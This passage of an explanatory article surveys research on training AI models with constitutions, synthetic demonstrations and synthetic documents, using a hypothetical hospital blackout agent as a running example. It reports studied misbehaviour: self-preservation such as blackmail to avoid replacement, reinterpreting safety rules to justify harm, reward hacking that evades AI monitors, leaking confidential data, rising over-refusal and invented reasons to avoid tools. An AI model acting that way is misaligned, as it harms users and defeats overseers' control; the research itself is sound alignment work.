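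They trained two Qwen models on each specification, first with documents about it (a form of midtraining) and then with example answers that included reasoning, and kept the amount of training text equal. They then ran the agentic misalignment evaluation, in which an office agent can cause harm to avoid being replaced. Both longer specifications led to less misaligned behavior than the bare rules did.

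The clearest difference was in what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, where a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful act:

| Specification | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5 | Policy misuse, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Five bare rules | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

An agent given a rule against cutting power during operations, but not the reason for it, might decide that an operation is not "really" under way while the surgeon waits for a scan. Adding subrules would block only the excuses that their writer foresaw. Someone who knows the purpose of the rule would find such an excuse hard to believe, and the same seems to be true of these models.

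The result for Qwen2.5 is substantial, but on Qwen3 the bare rules already left little misuse, so the gap between reasons and subrules was only two percentage points. All the figures come from one model family and one set of office scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues found further support for giving reasons when they trained models on advice about difficult dilemmas.

### When later training rewards breaking the rules

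After teaching a model a constitution, developers often train it further with reinforcement learning on other tasks, and careless scoring can reward conduct that the constitution forbids. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, November 2026) reports what happens when developers deliberately reward such conduct.

They wrote three constitutions for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, again with five shared rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favor America, and prefer certain cheeses. They included the last two because the original model had no such preferences, which made it easy to see whether the training had worked. One constitution gave no reasons. In another, the reason to follow the rules was that the constitution assigned them. In the third, the other four rules were derived from the rule about America. For example, the model should avoid harm because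 America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI.

The researchers trained a model on each constitution with synthetic documents, example answers, and reinforcement learning with a Claude judge. All three models learned their cheese preferences, and when asked to explain a choice, each cited the motive it had been given. The researchers then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests rewritten as math problems, while still penalizing harmful answers to requests in plain language.

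Without character training, the rate of harmful answers to the math versions rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps. The character-trained models had reached 60% by then, but after 120 steps they were about as harmful as the model without character training. When the researchers kept rewarding obedience to the constitution on some of the other prompts, the rate still reached 65%. The rule against harm may not have caused the delay, since a model trained on a constitution without that rule learned the bad behavior about as slowly.

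In 92% of their harmful answers, the models argued in their written reasoning that their rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the model without character training. One model described a shiv as "just a small weapon", and another argued that fraud with stolen credit cards was acceptable because it threatened nobody's life. Models with reasons for their rules argued this way about as often as models without such reasons.

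Rewards for cheating on programming tasks had a similar effect. The character-trained models learned to cheat, and on one of the two coding tests, AI monitors caught fewer of their cheats than of the original model's. Some effect of the character training remained, because these models still cheated about half as often as the original on simple text tasks unlike the ones used for the rewards.

### Why the two experiments disagree

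Li and colleagues asked whether giving a model reasons for its rules helps it interpret them in an unfamiliar situation, while Khursheed and colleagues asked mainly whether reasons keep a model following its rules when it is rewarded for breaking them. Reasons could easily help with the first and not the second. A nurse who understands why a drug has a maximum dose will handle an unusual patient better than one who has only memorized the number, but may still start exceeding the dose after a year of bonuses for doing so.

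The reasons also differed in quality. Li and colleagues wrote each explanation so that the rule would follow naturally from it. "Avoid harm, because harm would damage trust in American AI" is a poor reason, and it gives a model no grounds to object to harm that nobody will trace back to the AI. Khursheed and colleagues chose loyalty to one country as a test case, and their result doesn't rule out that better reasons would last longer.

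Khursheed and colleagues' experiment was smaller in other ways. They trained one 20-billion-parameter model once on each constitution, so chance could hide or create a modest difference between constitutions. Li and colleagues repeated their training four times on two models. But Khursheed and colleagues also compared their models before rewarding them for misbehavior, which is closer to Li and colleagues' test, and still found little difference. Reasons gave at most a slight advantage on the agentic misalignment evaluation, where the models without a substantive reason did somewhat worse than the original gpt-oss-20b and the one with the American reason did about the same.

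Their rewards were deliberately extreme, with the math trigger in half of the training data, and a developer would be unlikely to reward harmful answers so openly. But the hospital network could easily build a simulated blackout whose scorer counts the hours each hospital has power and ignores a patient who dies during a transfer. Reinforcement learning would then reward the agent for finding excuses to break its rules, and a well-argued constitution would probably not prevent this. In the harmful-request experiment, such excuses were at least visible in the models' reasoning. Khursheed and colleagues suggest monitoring for reasoning that justifies ignoring the rules. This could alert the developer during training that the scorer is at fault.

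### Blind spots, conflicts and recitation

When the same model drafts an answer and criticizes it, the criticism can miss what the draft missed. If the model lacks the fact that a ventilator's battery lasts four hours, its plan will not account for the battery and its criticism will not catch the omission. A judge trained on similar text may miss it too. Bai and colleagues tested judges on 438 comparisons and found them close to models trained on human preferences, but people had written those comparisons about kinds of harm they already understood. Khursheed and colleagues used Claude models to generate training data, supply the reward and score most of the results. Their main findings held when they checked them with other judges. Such a check can catch errors specific to one judge, but not errors that all the judges share. The hospital network would do better to have doctors read a sample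 of the judge's decisions.

Principles can also conflict. Bai and colleagues applied one randomly chosen principle to each comparison, which settles conflicts by averaging. Suppose half the comparisons use a principle about irreversible harm, and the answer that protects the operation gets a label of 0.9 from the judge. The other half use a principle about saving the most lives, and the same answer gets 0.2. The labels average 0.55, so the preference model learns to slightly favor protecting the operation. Nobody at the hospital chose that balance, and it would shift if someone added a second principle about saving lives. OpenAI's chain of command resolves conflicts between instructions from different sources, but Mowshowitz notes that the five values often conflict with each other.

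A model can also learn to use the language of its constitution without following it. When Bai and colleagues trained their model for too long, it began adding phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to hostile requests. Khursheed and colleagues found a more serious case. They added questions about the constitution, including some about not gaming a metric, to the training that rewarded cheating, and they rewarded good answers. The models cheated on the coding tests as much as they did without those questions. A hospital agent might likewise explain well why patients come before buildings and still send the power to the largest building.

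### Learning a constitution from labelled cases

So far, people have written the principles. If a developer has a few cases with known answers, a model can instead propose rules that fit them. *MAC* (Thareja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) does this for marking private information in documents. One model applies the current rules to a batch of documents, and a second uses the errors to choose whether to add, edit or remove a rule. Two others write new rules or revise existing ones. The system keeps a change only if it improves the score on that batch, and finally returns the set of rules that scored best on separate validation documents.

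The rules learned from 160 training documents in each field beat the best ready-made tools. Their F1 scores were 67.3 against 57.3 on legal documents, 45.5 against 44.7 on financial ones and 26.7 against 12.0 on medical ones. One legal rule marks specific dates tied to personal events, such as a birth, but not vague phrases like "on a day in June". The model's weights never change, so people can edit the rules directly. But the test sets had only 16 documents each, and the medical score is still low.

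The hospital network could run the same procedure on its 44 decisions. It might well produce the rule "send power to the largest hospital", which fits all of them. But a doctor could cross out this mistake, because it would be written in plain English rather than hidden in a model's weights. The procedure still couldn't produce a rule about fuel on the third day, because the records end before then.

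### An objection to any fixed constitution

In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that no fixed statement of values can keep an increasingly capable and autonomous system aligned. The argument combines three older problems. First, David Hume observed that facts about what people do never settle what they ought to do. Spizzirri says that in constitutional training, the model learns which rewrites count as compliant, which differs from learning what a principle means. Second, Isaiah Berlin held that some values, such as liberty and equality, have no common measure. On this view, a constitution that asks for both helpfulness and harmlessness states the conflict between them without resolving it. Third, AI systems change the world in which people wrote the values down. For example, consent once meant explicit approval, but a user who has grown attached to an assistant over months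 may approve anything it suggests.

Each known remedy runs into one of the other problems. Collecting more data about people's choices doesn't help if those choices reflect irreconcilable values, and balancing several values doesn't help if their meanings keep shifting. Spizzirri argues that the trap arises when a specification stops responding to the activity it governs, and that regular updates only replace "one dead snapshot with a fresher dead snapshot". He wants a system whose values keep forming through its interactions with the world, but he leaves open whether anyone can build one.

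*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) gives some independent support to the worry about fixed values. It simulates people whose assistants learn and influence their values. At each step, the assistant's estimate of its user's values moves some way towards the user's current values, while the user's values are pulled back towards the estimate. When society changes, a strong fixed pull can hold people to outdated values, and a more adaptive assistant reduces this risk. The model assumes that each environment has a best set of values, an assumption Berlin would have disputed.

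Spizzirri's argument shows why no text will ever be complete, but a developer has to choose between incomplete texts, and the drop in policy misuse from 20% to 2% matters more for that choice. He also accepts that a fixed specification is often adequate for a bounded tool under outside supervision, which describes the hospital agent reasonably well. His alternative, a system that keeps revising its values through experience, could change them for the worse, as Khursheed and colleagues' models in effect did when experience rewarded excuses. Revision by people, in steps that others can inspect, is slower but easier to reverse.

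Revising a constitution depends on having cases to learn from. A chatbot's developer can do so every few months in response to millions of conversations. The hospital network has one blackout every few years, so its agent would face the first long one with principles that nobody has tested.

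## Synthetic examples of good conduct

The hospital network can't record good decisions from the third day of a blackout until a blackout lasts that long, but it can have a language model invent situations and write responses that follow the network's rules and the reasons behind them. The developer then fine-tunes the agent on thousands of these synthetic demonstrations as if they were real.

### How a model writes the examples

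Google DeepMind and Kutasov et al. at Anthropic describe much the same procedure. It first splits the guidance into parts so that the examples cover all of it. For each part, the model invents scenarios that test that part and writes each one as a user message, often with a system prompt. Given the surgery rule and the reason for it, the model might invent an engineer who, on the second night, asks the agent to cut power to an operating theater because the surgeon is only closing the wound.

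The model then drafts a response with the relevant guidance in its system prompt. In a separate conversation, it compares the draft with the guidance and rewrites the draft, much as in critique and revision. A last step filters out unrealistic or weak examples and near-duplicate prompts. As in deliberative alignment, the developer deletes the guidance from the prompts before training.

The prompts need revision too. DeepMind found it helpful to have the model answer without guidance first. If that answer is full of platitudes, the pipeline changes the prompt to force the model to deal with the details. Kutasov and colleagues noticed that their invented users often introduced themselves by name and explained far more than a real person would. Some system prompts also stated that the model had access to information it had no tool for getting, and the model usually pointed this out. If a hospital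 prompt states that the agent can see every ventilator's battery level but includes no readings, the example will mostly teach the agent to point out missing readings.

### Training on near-copies of the test

Kutasov and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 on three honeypot scenarios, where it misbehaved 22% of the time on average. They first tried training on similar scenarios. They had Claude write tens of thousands of them, each with a strong goal for the AI and an unethical way to reach it, and a judge model kept only transcripts in which the AI resisted. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 of these transcripts, or 30 million tokens, reduced the misbehavior only to 15%.

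This was surprisingly little, since every transcript showed an AI turning down a temptation much like those in the test. Choosing transcripts with the preference model from Anthropic's ordinary training worked even less well. The researchers think that this model, like Claude, was poor at recognizing good behavior in these situations.

The researchers then changed how the model wrote its responses. The best version added a system prompt asking it to think carefully about the role of AI agents, to work openly within established rules, and to argue against unjust rules but leave the final decision to humans. They removed this prompt before training. The responses now included the ethical reasons for resisting, and training on them cut misbehavior to about 3%. Increasing the data to about 85 million tokens cut it to about 1%. The results were similar when every dataset had exactly 8,000 transcripts,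 so the better responses reduced misbehavior even without more data.

Two published excerpts show the effect of the extra prompt. In one, written without it, an agent that assesses damaged ships competes with a rival AI. It discusses speed and safety at length, then rules out sabotaging the rival in a single sentence. In the other, written with the prompt, an agent considers changing the performance data that will decide its future. It notes that this would falsify records, agrees that the comparison is unfair, and plans to object through the proper channels. Both agents behave well, but only the second gives reasons that would apply to a different temptation. This reasoning appears in the visible reply because the researchers had turned off the model's private thinking in these datasets.

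### Giving advice to people with dilemmas

The most efficient dataset, "difficult advice", looked much less like the test. In each conversation, a user who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight asks the AI what to do. The AI only gives advice about the user's dilemma. Three million tokens of these conversations reduced misbehavior as much as 85 million tokens of honeypots had.

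In one of the published conversations, a cybersecurity architect for a power grid explains that staff must approve any automatic defense that could affect more than 10% of the network's capacity. The grid adopted this rule after an automated response cut off 47,000 customers, but attackers now exploit the delay caused by waiting for approval. The architect wants to raise the limit to 20% or 25% and asks Claude which to choose. Claude declines to pick a number because the choice depends on details of the grid and should involve its operations staff and leadership. It suggests automating only defenses that are low-impact and easy to reverse, preparing approved plans for known attacks, and allowing for heat waves, when hospitals depend on continuous power. The conversation doesn't show a model how to allocate power in a blackout, but it does show good reasons for leaving such decisions to people.

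The pipeline for this dataset had six steps:

1. Split the constitution into small sections.
2. Generate scenarios in which a user wants help with a difficult problem that has moderately high stakes.
3. Draft the prompt.
4. Review the prompt and improve it.
5. Generate a response, using a system prompt that encourages answers in line with the constitution.
6. Review the whole conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution, and rewrite the response to fit it better.

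Kutasov and colleagues removed some steps to see which mattered. Misbehavior was 2% without step 4, within the margin of error of the full pipeline's result, but 19% without step 6, hardly better than with no training. DeepMind also considers the critique and rewrite the most important stage, and advises developers on a budget to save their best model for it.

Claude Sonnet 4 improved after training on data it had written itself. It could evidently already write a good response when given the constitution and a second attempt, and the training taught it to do so without either. This makes it less surprising that a small amount of data was enough. It also suggests that the method works best when the model already has the knowledge it needs, and a model is more likely to know enough about blackmail than about diesel supplies.

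### What a better score shows

A developer who trains a model on near-copies of a test can't tell whether it has learned to behave well in general or just in scenarios of that type. Training on the advice data makes it less likely that the improvement is limited to those scenarios, because no AI in the data faces a dilemma of its own or has to decide whether to act on one. Any improvement on the honeypots has to come from something that giving advice and taking action have in common. Kutasov and colleagues also ran an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misbehavior. The model trained on advice did better overall than the models trained on either the smaller or larger honeypot dataset.

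Anthropic trained two of its released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on synthetic honeypots. Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. Training on near-copies of the blackmail test removed a useful warning of a broader problem while leaving much of that problem in place. For the same reason, Haiku 4.5's perfect score on the test is weak evidence that it behaves well in other situations.

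Other developers' models now pass the original test as well. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports no harmful actions in 48 runs of a blackmail scenario and a corporate espionage scenario on four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. It attributes this to the scenarios having been public for so long that current training covers them, and calls for harder, less public ones.

Training on good examples can also hide bad behavior that remains in situations the examples don't cover. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI models on code with security flaws, which is known to make models misbehave on unrelated questions. When they mixed in ordinary helpful conversations, the misbehavior seemed to go away. With 20% flawed code in the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions. But when the system prompt asked for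 the answer as a Python string, which resembled the flawed code, the rate was 22.3%. Code-related prompts could also bring out misbehavior when training on the flawed code came first, followed by training on up to 10,000 helpful conversations.

The problem in that experiment came from bad training data rather than a coverage gap, so it may be worse than most developers face. It is still a reason to vary the format of synthetic examples. If all the hospital's examples are chats with a polite engineer, the agent may behave well in chats but worse when its only input is a stream of meter readings.

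### Results on other models

Kutasov and colleagues warn that their methods may depend on details of Anthropic's training. Two other teams have since tried similar pipelines on open models. In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could improve without help from a stronger one. They gave Qwen 3.6-27B a specification, based partly on Claude's constitution, and a short list of domains and risks. The model generated 935 starting scenarios, turned them into 14,274 prompts with a scoring guide for each, and judged its own answers.

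All of the training was on single-turn chats, but behavior also improved in tests where the model acts as an agent. Average misbehavior on the agentic misalignment evaluation fell from 79.1% to 3.8%. On AgentHarm, which measures how far a model carries out harmful requests that require tools, the score fell from 22.6 to 14.8, while performance on harmless versions of the tasks stayed the same. A simpler method, with plainer prompts and answers written with the specification in view, had already reduced the agentic misalignment rate to 11.6%, so most of that improvement did not require the more elaborate pipeline.

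The team also had the model check each task for consistency with the specification and reject tasks that were too easy. In a reinforcement learning version, removing these checks and the revisions that followed raised the misbehavior rate from 9.0% to 20.3%. The amount of data made less difference. Training on one attempt per starting scenario reduced the rate to 9.8%, two attempts to 1.1%, and eight attempts, the number used for the main result, to 3.8%.

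Of the specifications tested, safety principles alone reduced misbehavior the most, but the model's score on harmless AgentHarm tasks fell from 76.6 to 66.8. Detailed subrules worked about as well as reasons, and both worked better than titles alone. Li and colleagues had found a clearer advantage for reasons, so it is still uncertain how much of the benefit comes from the reasons themselves and how much from the added detail.

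Much of the improvement also depended on the model thinking before it answered. With thinking turned off, the trained model misbehaved in 38.4% of runs, compared with 84.0% for the original. If the hospital network turned off its agent's reasoning to get faster decisions, it could lose much of the benefit of the synthetic examples.

In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) tested whether the values in the data mattered or whether any carefully written conversations would do. They used Claude Opus 5 to generate about 18,000 documents, a mix of difficult advice and stories, from Claude's constitution. They generated a matching set from a handbook on careful work that didn't cover values. The values did matter, since the constitution data made small open models more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), while the handbook data made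 them less resistant. Their main method subtracts the effect of the handbook data from that of the constitution data. With this method, the models almost stopped leaking embarrassing information in agentic tests, but refusals of harmless requests rose by 10 to 18 percentage points, and the models got somewhat worse at coding and using tools.

### Patterns that no single example reveals

DeepMind trained Gemini 3 Flash on synthetic conversations showing traits from a written list, then evaluated it on four tests that differed from the training data. In one, the model plays a therapist whose client becomes increasingly delusional. The training produced mild to significant improvements on all four tests, with little loss of general ability. It took several attempts to get these results because the model learned unintended things from the early datasets.

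One dataset was supposed to teach the model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear. Each example was reasonable on its own, but almost every conversation in the dataset called for a clarifying question, so the trained model asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" A person reviewing the examples one at a time would not have noticed the problem.

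DeepMind now checks its datasets in three passes:

- **Scan:** A language model reads batches of conversations and lists the patterns that recur in each.
- **Cluster:** The pipeline merges similar patterns and drops any that appeared in only one scan.
- **Rate:** A language model looks for each remaining pattern in a larger sample and counts how often it occurs.

The check showed that many of the training responses began by validating the user's feelings. The researchers suspected that this had made the model more willing to go along with a client's delusions, so they removed those examples and retrained it. The share of the model's responses that began this way fell from 26% to 20%, but it went along with delusions about as much as before. Removing examples that began by agreeing or disagreeing with the user reduced that habit from 52% to 41%, again with little change in the delusion score.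 Models can pick up habits that a behavioral test does not detect, and removing the obvious examples only partly removes a habit.

Leaving something out of the data can also change the model. DeepMind's synthetic conversations contained no tool calls, and training on them sometimes made the model worse at using tools. This can look like good behavior, because a model that can't use a tool may make up a reason for not using it, which a safety test may count as a refusal. A hospital agent that could no longer send commands would never cut power to an operation, so it would get a perfect score on the surgery rule. DeepMind found that mixing the synthetic conversations with ordinary fine-tuning data helped a lot.

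### When "if X then Y" becomes "always Y"

In DeepMind's explanation of the clarification problem, developers want the model to learn "if X, then Y", where Y is a trait and X is a situation that calls for it. If X is true in nearly every example, the model can do just as well in training by learning "always Y". This is another case of an ambiguous motive, and generated data is especially prone to it because the pipeline starts from a trait and creates situations that bring it out.

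*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi et al., 2026) traced a failure of this kind to about 250 of the 940,000 examples used to train the open model Tülu 3. The examples taught it to reject false claims in questions such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", but it also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod. The researchers reduced the problem by retraining the model either without these examples or with additional, similar questions whose claims were true. The retrained models still rejected more than 90% of the false claims.

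Murray and colleagues also found signs of the same problem in leading commercial models, though they could not inspect the training data. When they asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5+8=13, it replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13.

The hospital network could easily make this mistake. If it asked a model for dramatic dilemmas, the model might repeatedly write cases in which the agent has to protect a small hospital full of ventilator patients from a selfish large one. Those examples would teach the agent to favor the smallest hospital, whereas the 44 real decisions had allowed it to learn "send power to the largest hospital".

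SIGMA's scenarios come in pairs, which may help with this. The two versions are nearly identical but differ in one fact that changes the right response, such as whether the agent has authorization. In the hospital scenario, an operation at the large hospital could have two hours to go, while the small hospital's ventilator batteries last one more hour in one version and six in the other. The agent should let the operation finish only if the batteries last six hours. An agent that always favored one hospital would get half of these examples wrong.

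### What the generator passes on

The pipeline can't supply facts about the deployment setting that the generating model lacks. If the model assumes that fuel trucks keep running during a blackout, it will write scenarios in which fuel arrives on time, and it will miss the error when it rewrites and filters them. A human controller who made this mistake would spoil a few records, but a generator can repeat it in 10,000 conversations, and the agent would learn to plan on deliveries that won't arrive. Removing duplicates doesn't help, since the conversations can differ in every other way.

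A generator can also pass on tendencies that are hard to see in the text. Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash write about 1,000 records of agents using tools. Some of the agents did harmful things, such as shutting down another agent's process. After Llama 3.3 70B trained on these records, it leaked confidential information in 24.9% of runs of an agentic misalignment scenario, up from 4.6%. When it trained on the records with every harmful action removed, it still leaked in 24.6% of runs.

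Records that were harmless from the start raised leaking less, but still to 15.5%. Harmless records that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote for the same tasks raised it to 11.0%. Dixit suspects that details such as the choice and order of tools carry the tendency, but does not know which ones. The experiment used one base model and a single prompt for each scenario, and fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safety training by itself. A public tool-use dataset also raised leaking, to 7.3%. Even so, a developer should be wary of having a model write examples of bad conduct and then editing them into examples of good conduct.

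Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* likewise reports that filtering undesirable responses out of fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly. Choosing a generator that already behaves well is safer. Kutasov and colleagues, for example, generated the advice data with Claude Sonnet 4 because the more capable Claude Opus 4 was more prone to agentic misalignment.

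Missing facts are easier to deal with, as long as somebody knows them. The network could ask its engineers and doctors to list what they know about battery life, fuel deliveries and patient transfers, and include that list in every generation prompt. They could also read a sample of the finished conversations. The staff who worked through the 31-hour blackout would be the best to ask, though even they have not experienced a third day without power.

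## Synthetic documents about the intended behavior

The facts the network's engineers and doctors list for the generator could also go into articles, memos and stories. A language model might write a trade-magazine report on how the agent rationed diesel on the third night of a blackout, an auditor's memo on why it let an operation finish, and a short story about a controller who works alongside it. These texts describe what the agent does and why, but don't show it responding to anyone. The developer trains the model on thousands of them, usually before fine-tuning.

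### How documents differ from conversations

In synthetic document training, the model trains on each document as plain text, as in pretraining, without user and assistant turns. Developers usually mix in ordinary text to protect the model's other skills, and Baines and colleagues used equal amounts of synthetic and ordinary text. When the documents discuss a model specification, Li and colleagues call the method model spec midtraining.

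Synthetic documents can change a model's behavior because models can act on statements they have seen only in training. *Social Priors* (2026) cites several experiments that found this, including one in which models worked out a pattern spread across many documents. In an early test, Anthropic trained models on fictional documents about reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task). Documents in favor of reward hacking made models do it more, documents against it made them do it less, and the changes often lasted through further training.

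Training on the same content works less well when it is written as chats. Kutasov and colleagues took several sets of documents about Claude's values and turned each into chats in which a user asks about the assistant's values and the assistant answers from the document. Models trained on the documents recalled the facts better and made up fewer than models trained on the chats, though the gap was smaller on open-ended questions. The researchers suggest that a model gets most of its knowledge from documents in pretraining, and that chats mainly teach it how to use that knowledge. A model trained on chats full of unfamiliar claims may therefore learn that the assistant tends to make things up. For example, a thousand chats in which the hospital agent states how much diesel is left could teach the model to invent a figure.

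Good documents are hard to write. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports weeks of failed attempts with Gemini 3 Flash, many of which damaged the model's general abilities. The researchers now plan three things before generating a document: which trait it should show, what the model does because of that trait, and how the reader will learn the reason. They also ban two recurring plots: one where a character complains about Gemini and then realizes it was right all along, and one that reads like corporate publicity. They did not test these changes separately, so some may not matter.

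### The cheese experiment

Li and colleagues showed that documents can determine which motive a model learns when its demonstrations fit more than one. They wrote two specifications with the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One explained the preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other by a liking for American things. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, each on documents about one of the specifications, then fine-tuned both on identical chats about cheese.

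The chats were consistent with either value, but the two models generalized from them differently. The first favored cheaper options in art, transportation and fashion, while the second expressed more pro-American views on economic and cultural questions.

Reading a lot about affordability might make a model favor cheap things without any help from the cheese. Li and colleagues found that documents and chats together had a larger effect than documents alone. Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment on six models and measured how much the two kinds of training added to each other. If T is how strongly a model expresses the value, the measure is

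interaction = [T(documents and chats) − T(chats only)] − [T(documents only) − T(neither)]

Suppose the model chooses the affordable option 40% of the time with neither documents nor chats, 50% with documents only, 45% with chats only and 70% with both. The interaction is (70 − 45) − (50 − 40), or 15 percentage points. A positive number means the documents changed what the model learned from the chats.

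Baines and colleagues tested two values on each of six models. Of the twelve results, six were clearly positive, one was borderline, and five showed no clear effect. Llama had an interaction of 16 points for the American value but none for affordability, while Mistral Nemo had 20 points for affordability and almost none for the American value. They trained each model only once and had to reconstruct some of the original data, which may account for part of the unevenness. Still, a developer could not assume that the method would work for a particular model and value.

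### Doing more with fewer demonstrations

Li and colleagues then tried the method on the agentic misalignment evaluation. Their specification explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why a model should distrust its own arguments that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They trained the models on documents about the specification, then fine-tuned them on single-turn chats that followed it. The evaluation was much less like a chat, since the model had to act as an office agent.

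| Training | Misbehavior, Qwen2.5-32B | Misbehavior, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning with reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

The middle row is the supervised stage of deliberative alignment, without the reinforcement learning. When Baines and colleagues reran the published models, the documents still greatly reduced misbehavior on Qwen2.5, which was 3.3% with them and 47.9% without them. On Qwen3 the figures were 10.7% and 14.0%, so most of the benefit there came from fine-tuning.

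The advantage also depends on how many demonstrations the developer has. Li and colleagues kept the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the number of chats from 1,250 to 80,000. Documents helped at every size, and on Qwen2.5 they produced similar results with about 40 times fewer chats. On Qwen3, they reduced the number of chats needed by a factor of about 60 for chats without written reasoning and 10 for chats with it. But with the most chats and written reasoning, Qwen3 did about as well without documents, and both versions scored so close to zero that the test could no longer distinguish them.

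Documents helped most when chats were scarce, which is encouraging for a developer with few demonstrations. But 1,250 chats is still far more than the hospital network's 44 decisions, and the chats were written to illustrate the specification.

### Constitution documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, together with fictional stories about AIs that behave well. Training on the largest mixture cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail and the constitution does not mention the test scenarios.

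The researchers added stories because a narrator can describe what a character is thinking as it makes a decision. If a model falls back on science fiction in situations its safety training doesn't cover, better fiction might give it a better example to follow. Many of the stories showed an AI with what the researchers call good mental health: it sets boundaries, doesn't dwell on its mistakes, and stays calm when a conversation gets difficult. Adding about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) reduced blackmail and other honeypot misbehavior by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the psychology matters or whether any stories about a kind and ethical AI would work as well.

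A 19% blackmail rate would be unacceptable in a released model. Anthropic uses documents alongside fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In a test on a smaller model, the improvement from constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks, which pushed the model in the same direction.

### Alignment pretraining

Developers can also include synthetic documents from the start of pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the text about AI, to test whether models misbehave partly because their training data contains so much about AIs that misbehave.

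Their test had 4,174 short scenarios, each with a good action and a tempting bad one. For 2,671 of the scenarios, they generated thousands of papers, news articles and stories in which an AI faces a similar choice and does the right thing. These documents made up about 1% of the training text. Adding them cut the rate of bad choices from 45% to 9% on those scenarios, and from 40% to 6% on the remaining ones, which had no matching documents. Filtering out most existing text about AI lowered the rates less, to 31% and 22%.

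The benefit persisted after ordinary fine-tuning and preference training. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on the documents made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained without them. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of base training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout, so a developer could add them to an existing model. Average scores on general benchmarks fell by 2 to 4 percentage points.

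Choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well through a long task, and these models were too weak to be tested on long tasks. Their later training also left out the reinforcement learning on reasoning problems that leading models now go through. The forum post *Alignment pretraining could backfire* warns that the documents might give a model a paranoid character that would be just as hard to train away, though it describes the evidence for this as weak.

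### Fading after later training

In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, OpenAI tested Tice and colleagues' documents on a stronger model, about the size of o4-mini. It trained one version on 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved AIs, another on 230,000 of those about badly behaved AIs, and a third on neither. All three then went through reasoning training on mathematics, code and related questions.

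On Tice and colleagues' own two-choice questions, the models ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller. On five of seven chat tests, good and bad documents led to similar behavior. The model trained on good documents blackmailed less, but the one trained on bad documents gave better answers on a benchmark about concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well on the chat tests as the model trained without extra documents, so training on documents about alignment may have helped regardless of how the AIs in them behaved. On tests with agents, the three models' averages were indistinguishable.

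OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents. This made the test hard, because Li and colleagues' largest gains came from combining documents with matching demonstrations. The test also covered only one type of document, fictional scenarios that don't explain a specification. Still, the result shows that a developer can't assume that adding such documents before training a model to reason will make it behave better as an agent.

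Harmless training can also weaken good behavior. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) further trained two of Li and colleagues' published Qwen3 models on generic instructions unrelated to safety. At the worst point, the model that had only been fine-tuned had lost 88% of its improvement on the misalignment test, while the one first trained on documents had lost 39%. Each result comes from a single run, but the difference is large.

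In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained a small Llama model on about 3,000 documents linking AI assistants with compassion for animals. It scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers. The advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 unrelated examples. The original comparison was also uneven, because the documents contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens as the questions and answers.

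### What 164 examples can undo

Baines and colleagues studied what happens when a few demonstrations contradict the documents. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk's charter defines which crews qualify and gives preference to those that have had the least work, regardless of cost. A clerk that maximized only profit would pick the cheapest crew.

The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of text about clerks who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the charter and profit favored the same crew. In new cases where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When 164 of the 8,192 examples instead showed a clerk choosing profit over the charter, the figure fell to 13%.

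The full results include models that had read nothing about the charter, and models whose 164 unambiguous examples favored it:

| Model | Charter documents | All examples ambiguous | 164 favor the charter | 164 favor profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | No | 37% | 77% | 5% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Yes | 90% | 92% | 13% |
| Gemma 3 27B | No | 43% | 85% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Yes | 75% | 91% | 5% |

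The documents made a big difference when all the examples were ambiguous, but almost none with 164 examples favoring profit. In that case, increasing the documents to a billion tokens raised GLM's score only from 13% to 17%. The 164 examples favoring the charter had just as strong an effect as those favoring profit. For Gemma, they did more on their own than 190 million tokens of documents. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of CoinRun levels had a similarly large effect.

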